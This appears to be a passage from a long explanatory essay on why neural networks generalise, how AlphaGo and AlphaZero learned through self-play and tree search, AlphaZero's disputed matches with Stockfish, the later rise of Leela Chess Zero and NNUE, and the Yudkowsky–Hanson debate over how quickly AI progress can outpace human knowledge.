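A second explanation concerns flat minima, settings of the parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the randomness of training in small batches steers networks towards flat minima, and that these generalise better. The paper also reports the objection that flatness depends on how one writes the network down. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns its input unchanged when a = b = 1, and also when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Adding 0.01 to b changes the output by 1% in the first version and doubles it in the second. Both versions compute the same function and so generalise identically, which means flatness measured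 in this simple way can't be the cause.

The third explanation, implicit regularisation, holds that gradient descent tends towards certain solutions, as it did towards (1, 1) in the example with two weights. This has been proven for linear models, but even there small weights aren't a reliable sign of good generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear model and got 1.2% of new digits wrong. After they preprocessed the images, the error halved to 0.6%, although the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. Much less is certain for deep networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) says that rigorous analysis is generally limited to simple settings. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer", in which case gradient descent may not be the reason they generalise. The bias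 could lie in the networks themselves, if most of the parameter settings that fit real data compute fairly simple functions.

The three explanations overlap, and some bias towards simplicity is probably part of the answer, but none of them is yet a complete theory. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that mathematicians can characterise double descent rigorously in linear regression and a few related models, but still lack a complete account.

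A commenter on the forum essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* went further, arguing that theory makes no prediction about what deep networks do on new examples. The commenter compared two problems. The first is to determine whether a few secret positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of 1s, when the training answers are occasionally wrong. A very short program can compute this, but a network must be enormous to learn it. The second is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which hundreds of scientists failed to solve for decades and networks learned to do. The commenter said that any useful definition of "simple" would have to rank the protein problem as simpler than the bit problem, and that nobody had such a definition.

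The same comment claimed that every published limit on test error is vacuous in practice, which is wrong if Wilson's account of the language models is right. But the comment's main complaint still holds. Wilson's formula needs the network's training error and compressed size, which are known only after training, so it can't predict which problems a network will learn. It also limits only the average error over new cases from the same source as the training data, not the error on any particular input or on inputs from elsewhere.

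So the second premise fails as a general rule, although it holds for some tasks and some stages of training. The photograph experiments don't challenge the third and fourth premises, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. Grokking comes closest to challenging the third, since the network worked out divisions it had never seen. But Power and colleagues split the table at random, so practically every number appeared many times in the training data, whereas Marcus's networks were never trained on examples with a 1 in the last place. None of these results challenge the fifth premise, which is about planning, because none of the networks had to choose an action that affected what happened next.

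## How AlphaZero learned chess

A chess program has to choose moves, and each move affects the positions it faces later. AlphaZero chose its moves by combining a neural network with a search program. DeepMind had developed this combination for Go, and by the time the company applied it to chess in December 2017, it had removed most of the human knowledge built into the first version.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

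In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo made the search manageable with two networks. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on likely moves. A value network predicted the winner, so the search could stop before the end of the game.

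AlphaGo's policy network first trained on 160,000 games between strong human players on an internet server, and learned to predict the human's move in 57% of test positions. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely and the moves from its losses less likely. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

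AlphaGo's value network overfitted at first. DeepMind trained it on positions from the human games to predict each game's result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on test positions. The games contained about 29 million positions, but successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network had only 160,000 separate results to learn from, and it memorised them. Partly to cure this overfitting, the researchers then had the program play itself and took just one position from each of 30 million games. The error was then 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test.

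AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and did not use the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list three other changes. The earlier program had received some hand-made inputs, such as how many stones a move would capture, while AlphaGo Zero received only the stones on the board. It no longer used rollouts, which are fast games played to the end to estimate who is winning. It also replaced two networks with one that had two outputs. According to Plaat, merging the networks made the move predictions slightly less accurate but improved the value predictions, and added about 600 points on the Elo scale. (A player rated 600 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 97%.) After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

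AlphaGo Zero still relied on features specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaGo Zero also assumed that every game had a winner, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which had none of these three features. DeepMind also simplified the training. A new AlphaGo Zero network had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate self-play games, whereas AlphaZero used a single network that was updated continually.

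### The network's input and output

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Twelve show where the pieces are, with one grid for each type of piece on each side. The grid for White's knights, for example, has a 1 on every square with a white knight and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 grids for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven grids record whose turn it is, the move number, castling rights, and how long the game has gone without progress, which can lead to a draw under the rules of chess.

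The network has two outputs, the policy p and the value v. The policy is a list of probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, 73 for each starting square. Of the 73, 56 are moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight are knight moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. The value is a single number that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

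Nothing in this format indicates that a queen is worth more than a pawn. The exact format doesn't seem to matter much. When Silver and colleagues replaced the 73 grids of moves with one long list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

### How the search chooses a move

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The name comes from an older version that judged positions by playing random games from them. As OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the guide to an open-source version of the program, explains, the value output replaces those random games, and the policy output replaces the assumption that all moves are equally promising. One simulation has three steps:

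1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards, taking the move with the highest score at each position.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it once and store p and v. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead of v.
3. Go back up the path, add one to the visit count of every move on it, and include the new value in each move's average. The value changes sign at each step, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

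The score in the first step is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the probability that the network gave the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c determines how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

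Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 16 times in total and c is 1.5. Move A has P = 0.6, n = 12 and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.3, n = 4 and Q = 0.05. The remaining 10% of the probability is spread over twenty untried moves.

- Move A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 4/13 ≈ 0.38
- Move B: 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.41

Each of the untried moves scores 0.03, if its Q counts as zero. The search therefore tries B, although A has the better average and the higher probability. If the new visit leaves B's average at 0.05, B's score falls to 0.36 and A's rises slightly to 0.39, so the search returns to A. But if the visit reaches a position worth 0.65, B's average rises to 0.17 and its score to 0.48, and the search keeps exploring B.

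In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move. It then picked a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. If the search stopped after the 16 visits above, A would be three times as likely to be picked as B. In matches it normally played the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because a single overly high evaluation can give a rarely tried move a high average.

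AlphaZero's use of Monte Carlo tree search was unusual in chess. The strongest programs had used alpha-beta search for decades, and programs using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker. Alpha-beta search values a position by assuming that both sides choose their best moves, and it skips lines that provably cannot change the choice. Monte Carlo tree search averages evaluations instead, which Silver and colleagues suggest works better with a neural network, whose evaluations are sometimes badly wrong. If ten moves are all really worth 0, and a network rates nine of them correctly and the tenth at 0.6, a search that takes the best value will return 0.6, while a plain average is 0.06. AlphaZero's average gives the overrated move more weight, because the search visits it more often than the rest. But each further visit brings in evaluations of later positions, and these tend to correct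 the mistake.

### Training on self-play

AlphaZero began with random parameters, so its first games were close to random play. It played both sides, with a fresh search before every move. For each position the program stored π, the share of visits that each move had received, and later z, the result of the game for the player whose turn it was. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

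(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the visit shares. In the example above, the search gave A 12 of its 16 visits and B the other four, so π is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, while p was 0.6 and 0.3. The term is then about 0.68. If p matched π exactly, it would be about 0.56, the lowest possible. The last term, called weight decay, is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, multiplied by a constant (a different c from the one in the search).

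The search improves the network because its move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's, p. The network computes p from the current position alone, whereas π also reflects the later positions that the search examined. Training moves p towards π, so the network can then immediately suggest moves that previously took 800 simulations to find. The network also improves the search, because with better probabilities the search runs fewer simulations on poor moves, and with better values each simulation is more informative.

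The pawn endgame that White wins because the black king starts one square too far away shows how this can build up. An untrained network can't predict the winner, and 800 simulations are unlikely to reach checkmate from there. But some self-play games will end in checkmate by a king and queen, and the network can learn from their results that a king and queen beat a bare king. A search of the pawn endgame then only has to reach the pawn's promotion to a queen. Training on such searches and their results can teach the network to evaluate the pawn endgame correctly without search, so a search from an earlier position can stop when it reaches that endgame.

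This process isn't circular, because although early values are meaningless, z is always the true result of a game finished under the rules. That doesn't guarantee progress. Monte Carlo tree search converges on perfect play with unlimited simulations, but it may not with 800, and a program that plays only itself could cycle through the same strategies or become good only against its own habits. AlphaGo had guarded against this by playing randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero used only its latest parameters, and its games varied because of the random choice of moves and the noise it added to the probabilities at the start of each search. A lack of such variety had hurt KnightCap when it trained against itself. The evidence that AlphaZero's method is reliable is experimental. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess,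 shogi, and Go* that independent training runs all reached similar strength.

### How much data, and how much of it was new

Training for chess took 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, for a total of about 2.9 billion positions from 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and far fewer to train the network. The run took about nine hours.

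A typical chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves, so 44 million games contain roughly 3.5 billion positions. The timings fit this estimate. At 40 milliseconds a move, 5,000 chips each playing one game at a time would make 3.5 billion moves in just under eight hours. On these figures, the network trained on a typical position once or not at all.

Estimates of the number of possible chess positions usually range from about 10^44 to 10^47. Even by the lower estimate, AlphaZero's games covered fewer than one position in 10^34. This comparison exaggerates a little, because most possible positions would never arise in sensible play and some arise constantly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports how often positions occurred when programs used the same method to learn two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies followed a power law, in which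 a few positions recur very often and a great many hardly ever. Popular chess openings follow a similar pattern in human games.

Openings therefore repeat, but middlegames rarely do. If each player had only three reasonable choices at every turn, there would be about 10^19 ways to play the first 20 moves on each side. Many of these would lead to the same positions, but 3.5 billion would still be a tiny fraction of the distinct positions. A network that had merely memorised positions would be of little use by move 20. AlphaZero's network must have generalised, at least to positions like those in its own games.

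But it did so under very favourable conditions. Overfitting in the strict sense needs a limited set of examples that the network is trained on repeatedly, as in the random-label experiment. When almost every example is new, a low training error is already evidence of a low error on unseen cases. AlphaZero did train on an average of about 65 positions from each game, all labelled with that game's result, and a similar practice had made AlphaGo's value network overfit. But AlphaZero had 275 times as many games as there were in the human collection, and its network was also trained to predict moves. So it hardly tested what a large network does with a small, fixed set of data. AlphaGo's early value network, which overfit, was a better test of that.

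AlphaZero is more directly relevant to the premise that networks generalise only near their examples, because chess positions that look almost alike can require different moves. But AlphaZero's search can find many of these differences by exploring possible continuations, so the complete program's good play doesn't show how many the network could recognise alone.

### What people supplied

Critics disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero learned with no knowledge of chess except the rules. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of each game that they built in. Besides the rules and the grids for positions and moves, they used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of noise, and the typical length of a game to decide when to stop a long one and call it a draw. The list covers only knowledge of the games, not the general machinery, which people also designed.

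| Part of the system | Supplied by people | Produced by training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, their effects on the board, the result of a finished game | Nothing |
| Format | The grids for positions and moves | Nothing |
| Network | Convolutional layers and two outputs | All the parameters |
| Search | The selection rule, the averaging, 800 simulations a move, the noise | The probabilities and values that guide it |
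| Learning | The loss, the size of the training steps, the limit on game length | The games used as examples |
| Chess knowledge | No human games, openings or piece values | The ability to judge positions and moves |

The rules of chess prevented illegal moves and gave AlphaZero's search a perfect simulator, so the network didn't have to learn how a move changes the board. It had to learn everything about what makes one legal position or move better than another. By the end of training, AlphaZero had discovered and often played each of the 12 openings most popular with people, without being shown any of them.

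Convolution is harder to classify. A convolutional network uses the same weights across the whole board, and its early layers combine only neighbouring points. This suits Go, where the rules are the same all over the board and a group of stones survives only while it has an empty point next to it. It suits chess less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. DeepMind kept the design for chess anyway. Convolution therefore gave AlphaZero a useful assumption about boards in general, but hardly any knowledge specific to chess.

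The sceptics have a stronger point about the search, including its selection rule. People wrote this part of AlphaZero, which compares moves by following their consequences, and training did not influence its design. Darwiche had described the same arrangement in AlphaGo, and it does not refute the claim that fitting examples cannot produce planning.

DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with almost the same settings (the noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps differed). That is good evidence for a general training method, at least for board games with known rules. But each network was narrow. The chess network takes 8-by-8 grids, so it can't receive a Go position as input, and the shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned. Marcus's test of general game playing required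 learning in one game to help with the next, and DeepMind did not attempt this with AlphaZero.

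## AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, and what engines did next

Stockfish was a useful opponent for a program that had learned from the rules alone, because people had written nearly everything in it. Volunteers maintain it as an open-source project. AlphaZero faced version 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs.

### How Stockfish 8 chose its moves

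Stockfish 8 judged a position with a weighted sum, as KnightCap did, but a far more elaborate one. Silver and colleagues list some of its features: the values of the pieces, a bonus or penalty for each piece on each square, the number of squares the pieces can reach, pawn structure, the safety of the king, and a bonus for owning both bishops. Programmers chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. The evaluation was

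v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

where each φ measures one feature and each w is its weight. Take some invented weights, in units of a pawn. If White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) and has both bishops (+0.4) but an exposed king (−0.9), the position scores +0.5. A computer can work this out very quickly. The drawback is that an exposed king costs 0.9 whether or not the opponent has a queen to attack it with, unless a programmer thinks of adding a feature for that combination.

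The sum is also unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured a pawn, the sum puts White a pawn ahead even if Black can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore followed captures and other forcing moves until the position was quiet, and only then applied the sum.

Stockfish used alpha-beta search to look further ahead. Suppose it has found that move A is worth +0.3 to White against the best defence. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries for Black leads to −0.5. Move B can't be worth more than −0.5, so Stockfish drops it without examining Black's other replies. The number of positions it can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. With 35 legal moves in every position, a search four moves deep (counting both players' moves) ends in about 1.5 million positions. If the program always tries the best move first, it has to evaluate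 only 2,449 of them to get the same answer. With the worst order, it has to evaluate them all. Stockfish therefore did a lot of work to guess a good order, for example by running a shallower search first.

Stockfish also took shortcuts that could go wrong. One was to let a player pass. If the position was still excellent for that player, Stockfish assumed that a real move would do at least as well and searched no further. This assumption fails in endgames where every move makes things worse, so programmers added rules to recognise them. Another shortcut was to search moves less deeply if they came late in the order.

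Silver and colleagues refer to a "widely held belief" that alpha-beta search is inherently superior for chess, and cite a 2012 master's thesis and a 2016 paper on an engine called DeepChess. The belief was reasonable. Suppose White considers a move that allows ten replies, nine of which lose for Black and one of which wins. If a White win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the move is worth −1, but the plain average over the replies is +0.8. Monte Carlo tree search shifts its visits towards the winning reply only once the search has shown that reply to be good, and chess positions contain many such traps.

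Learned evaluation was not new either. KnightCap had done poorly when it learned from self-play, but a later program, Meep, learned the weights in its evaluation sum by playing itself, starting from random values, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. DeepChess used a neural network and reached the level of a strong grandmaster. Both relied on alpha-beta search. Programs that combined alpha-beta with a neural network had been too slow to compete with those using the best handcrafted evaluations.

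### Two matches and their Elo margins

A year after announcing the first match, DeepMind published a second in *Science*.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo difference | about 100 | about 52 |
| Time | One minute a move | Three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
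| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions a second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The score counts a win as one point and a draw as half, so 28 wins and 72 draws make 28 + 36 = 64 points. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D gives

D = 400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, which implies an Elo advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100. In the second, 155 wins and 839 draws gave it 574.5 points from 1,000 games, which implies an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) put the second match at +104, twice what the score implies.

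AlphaZero's 155 wins and 6 losses gave it a margin of only 52 Elo points because top engines draw most of their games. Silver and colleagues point out that this compresses the Elo scale for chess. With the same wins and losses but no draws, the margin would be about 565 points.

Nearly all of AlphaZero's margin in 2017 came from its games as White. It won 25 of those 50 games and only three of its 50 as Black. The hundred games also included repeated openings. Three of the ten games DeepMind released reached the same position after White's eleventh move, so a weakness in Stockfish's handling of one opening could have counted several times.

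In 2017 DeepMind also had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 100 games from each of the 12 openings most popular with people. AlphaZero came out ahead from every opening. Altogether it won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24, for a score of 61% and a difference of about 78 Elo points. So it could be beaten when it couldn't choose its own opening, but its advantage didn't depend on a few favourite lines.

The 2018 tests repeated the matches from popular human openings and added a match from the openings used in the 2016 TCEC final. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won that match convincingly too, although both programs lost more games because many TCEC openings favour one side. These matches are a mild test of the idea that networks fail on positions unlike their training examples, because the positions were all ordinary chess positions and the popular openings were familiar from self-play.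 Still, AlphaZero had come to concentrate on certain openings in self-play, and it outplayed Stockfish from positions that people had picked.

### The effect of thinking time

In 2017 DeepMind also measured how much each program improved with more time per move. AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish, and Silver and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief that alpha-beta search was superior. But Stockfish had little memory for storing the positions it had analysed, and a longer search is more likely to fill that memory. Some of the difference may therefore have come from this setting rather than the search method.

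The 2018 games with time handicaps are better evidence. Stockfish kept its full time, and AlphaZero still won with a tenth of that time, when it was examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

Counting positions understates how much computing AlphaZero did. Running its network once takes on the order of a billion multiplications, while Stockfish 8's evaluation sum took a tiny fraction of that work. The counts do show that doing far more work on each of far fewer positions was worthwhile. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network may explain the result because it let the search concentrate on the most promising lines.

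Some of the games suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation was better as well. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Chess.com that in most of the games he had seen, Stockfish evaluated its position as fine for some 20 moves while AlphaZero was winning, and then things went wrong very quickly. An engine that counts material will make this mistake if the damage appears beyond the end of its search. In several of the 2018 games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantages.

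### The dispute over fairness

Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions of the 2017 match within days. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed a statement from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the results "not particularly meaningful" by themselves. He said Stockfish's developers had worked hard on getting it to identify critical moments and spend extra time on them, and that a fixed minute for every move made this work useless. The version was also a year old, and it was running more search threads (parallel lines of calculation) than anybody had properly tested, with far too little memory for them. Romstad believed that under more normal conditions "the percentage of draws would have been much higher".

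Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where an engine stores positions it has analysed so that it need not analyse them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. A poster in the forum thread *Alpha Zero* calculated that this could hold at most 128 million positions. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, so even if it stored only one in ten, the table would be full about 18 seconds into each minute. Stockfish's threads also use the table to share results, so a full table weakens an engine running many threads more than one running few. Still, the poster guessed that the small table weakened Stockfish by less than AlphaZero's winning margin.

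In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), another critic made the same complaint about time, noting that most competitions between people or engines give each player a total time for the whole game. Other critics, including Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, said that the match would have been closer if Stockfish had had an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Stockfish's programmers had always expected it to have one.

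DeepMind's second set of tests dealt with most of this.

| Complaint about 2017 | What DeepMind did in 2018 | Did this answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB of hash memory | 32 GB | Yes |
| Too many threads | 44 threads on 44 processor cores, as at TCEC | Yes |
| One minute for every move | Three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move | Yes |
| No opening book | An extra match against a Stockfish variant with a strong book | Yes |
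| A year-old version | Version 8 in the main match, and an extra match against the version of January 2018 | Yes, up to that date |
| Unequal hardware | Each program on the hardware that suited it | Partly |
| Ten games released | 210 games released | Partly |

AlphaZero won all the extra matches. Romstad was right about draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%, and AlphaZero's Elo margin roughly halved. Some of that change may have come from the longer games, since both programs make fewer mistakes when they have more time. The two results suggest that the original conditions hurt Stockfish but were not the reason it lost.

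The argument about hardware is harder to settle. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. This comparison confuses training with playing. AlphaZero trained on thousands of Google's TPU chips, but in the matches it ran on a single machine with four, and Stockfish ran on a computer much more powerful than a laptop. Silver and colleagues compare one of the chips to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. According to ChessBase, a card that then sold for $1,200 was almost as fast.

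Stockfish could not have used those chips because it is built for ordinary processors, on which AlphaZero's network would be very slow. Giving the programs machines of equal price would favour a different one than giving them machines of equal power consumption. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and he thought this was the most exciting thing about it, because two such different programs both played better than any person.

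Romstad objected more strongly to DeepMind's emphasis on AlphaZero overtaking Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure he called highly misleading. The training ran on 5,000 chips, so four hours was equivalent to more than two years on a single chip. Hardly anyone outside a large company could afford that much computing.

Another problem was that DeepMind had chosen the conditions and run both programs, and it never released AlphaZero or entered it in a public tournament. Someone else had to build a similar program to provide independent evidence.

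### Leela Chess Zero

Romstad had suggested that volunteers might manage it by pooling their computers. In 2018 a group of programmers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that followed DeepMind's published method. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own machines.

Leela reached the TCEC final within about a year. That tournament is a better test than DeepMind's matches because neither team runs it, the developers enter their latest versions, Stockfish manages its own time, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. But Leela runs on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the argument about hardware still applies.

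| TCEC season | Final ended | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish's score against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Handcrafted | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | Handcrafted | 46.5–53.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | Handcrafted | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Handcrafted | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Neural network | 54.5–45.5 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Neural network | 56–44 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Neural network | 58.5–41.5 |
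| 25 | October 2023 | Neural network | 52–48 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Neural network | 57.5–42.5 |

Leela scored 202 points to Stockfish's 198 in the four finals they played while Stockfish still had a handcrafted evaluation. A team of volunteers had therefore reproduced AlphaZero's main achievement. Their program learned chess from self-play and played at least as well as the best conventional engine, under conditions that DeepMind didn't control.

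But those finals are also evidence that AlphaZero had not made handcrafted engines obsolete. When Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, came out in January 2020, the Stockfish team estimated that it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gain was larger than AlphaZero's margin in either match, but version 11 might still have lost to AlphaZero, because gains measured against an engine's own earlier versions often shrink against other opponents. ChessBase also reported in 2018 that DeepMind already had a stronger version of AlphaZero.

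### Stockfish's own neural network

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the engine. They took the design, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), from programmers of computer shogi. It solves the old problem of speed by reusing earlier calculations, since a single move changes very little on the board.

The first layer of the network stores a list of numbers for each piece on each square. Its result for a position is the sum of the lists for all the pieces present. Suppose a knight moves from f3 to g5. The new sum is

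h(new) = h(old) − W(knight on f3) + W(knight on g5)

With 30 pieces on the board, the program handles two lists instead of 30. In the original design the lists also depended on where the king stood, so a king move required a fresh calculation. The later layers are small enough for an ordinary processor to compute quickly. This design suits alpha-beta search, which examines enormous numbers of positions that differ by one move. AlphaZero's network has to process the whole board again for each position.

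Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, used the network for most positions and the old handcrafted evaluation for the rest. The developers tested it in pairs of games, with each engine playing both sides of the same opening. Against version 11, it won about ten times as many pairs as it lost. In July 2023 the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation.

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since it adopted the network. It met Leela in nine of those finals and scored 499 points out of 900, or 55%, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It won its twelfth title in a row in 2026, beating Reckless, a newer engine that also combines a small network with alpha-beta search, by 59 to 41. The Stockfish team released version 19 in September 2026 and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

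In 2017, Romstad feared that machine learning would mean there were no longer hundreds of different engines, because hobbyists couldn't afford the training. Small networks that run on ordinary processors made this much less of a problem. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* reported 39 engines in the tournament at the end of 2020, five of them new to the event.

### Evaluation and search

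AlphaZero differed from Stockfish 8 in both its learned evaluation and its search method, so it is unclear from its victory how much each contributed. Stockfish's developers later came much closer to a controlled experiment when they replaced the evaluation with a neural network and kept alpha-beta search. The engine became much stronger. The network, trained on examples, evaluated positions more accurately than the sum of terms that experts had refined for years, even though it had to be small enough to run millions of times a second.

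This counts against the view that a fitted function would be too smooth or too unreliable to judge chess positions. Programmers had put most of their understanding of chess into Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, and by 2023 they no longer needed it. But they still supply some knowledge through the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. AlphaZero had no comparable inputs.

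It is less clear whether alpha-beta or Monte Carlo tree search is better for chess. AlphaZero refuted the belief that alpha-beta was inherently better by beating Stockfish, then the champion, without it. Stockfish's later success with alpha-beta makes it equally hard to claim that Monte Carlo tree search is better. The network errors that had worried Silver and colleagues proved manageable in alpha-beta search, at least with NNUE's small networks and a search that resolves captures before evaluating a position.

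A direct comparison would give both methods the same network, but the choice of network would probably decide the winner. Alpha-beta needs a very fast evaluation because it examines so many positions, while Monte Carlo tree search can make good use of a slow and accurate one. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. No network of AlphaZero's size could evaluate positions that quickly. The better method therefore depends on the hardware and the size of the network. Stockfish's recent lead over Leela also reflects how much testing each project can do. Stockfish's volunteers have run more than 10 billion games to test changes to the program.

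Kaufman predicted in December 2018 that the strongest engine would probably combine neural networks with alpha-beta search. Stockfish now fits that description, but AlphaZero's method also contributed a good deal to it. The developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by one of Leela's much larger networks. Leela's networks learned to judge positions from self-play with Monte Carlo tree search.

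## How experts read the result

The best-known critics of deep learning did not change their minds when AlphaZero beat Stockfish. People who already favoured simple, general methods took the match as confirmation, while those who thought AI needs built-in structure pointed to what DeepMind had built in. The clearest reversals on record came in 2023, from people who cited language models. But AlphaZero and its predecessors did affect opinions about how fast a simple method can overtake human knowledge, an argument that began several weeks before the chess result.

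### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing since 2008 about how AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find a good enough design and leap far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected slower growth spread across the whole economy. He thought ability depends on a large stock of knowledge and many specialised parts, which no single group could produce alone.

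When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Yudkowsky claimed it within days as evidence for his side. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* sets out his case. AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. A single lab had built it, with a simpler design than its predecessor's and without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than them. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did".

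Yudkowsky had committed himself beforehand, so his lost bet is better evidence of a real change of view than most of what people wrote about these programs. But the bet was about AlphaGo, and about speed. AlphaGo Zero used Monte Carlo tree search in both training and play, which Yudkowsky left out when he described it as "built entirely out of neural nets" and contrasted its single network with the look-ahead search in the earlier AlphaGo. DeepMind had discarded human knowledge of Go but kept this human-developed search method.

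Hanson replied the same week. He praised DeepMind's work but denied that it was much evidence about broad ability. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. A sorting routine can put a million names in order almost instantly, and linear regression can predict some things better than any person. Together, these tools had not come close to the breadth of human ability. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, a step from N tools to N + 1. He argued that most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and that programmers spend most of their effort managing that complexity. The best evidence on whether broad ability needs such complexity would come from systems that already have broad ability, such as the human brain.

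Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool. They said it had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler one and played better as a result, which no one would expect from Hanson's account. The objection is fair, but a single case from a board game doesn't settle much. The objection would be stronger if AI systems kept gaining ability for many years, in many fields, without becoming more complicated.

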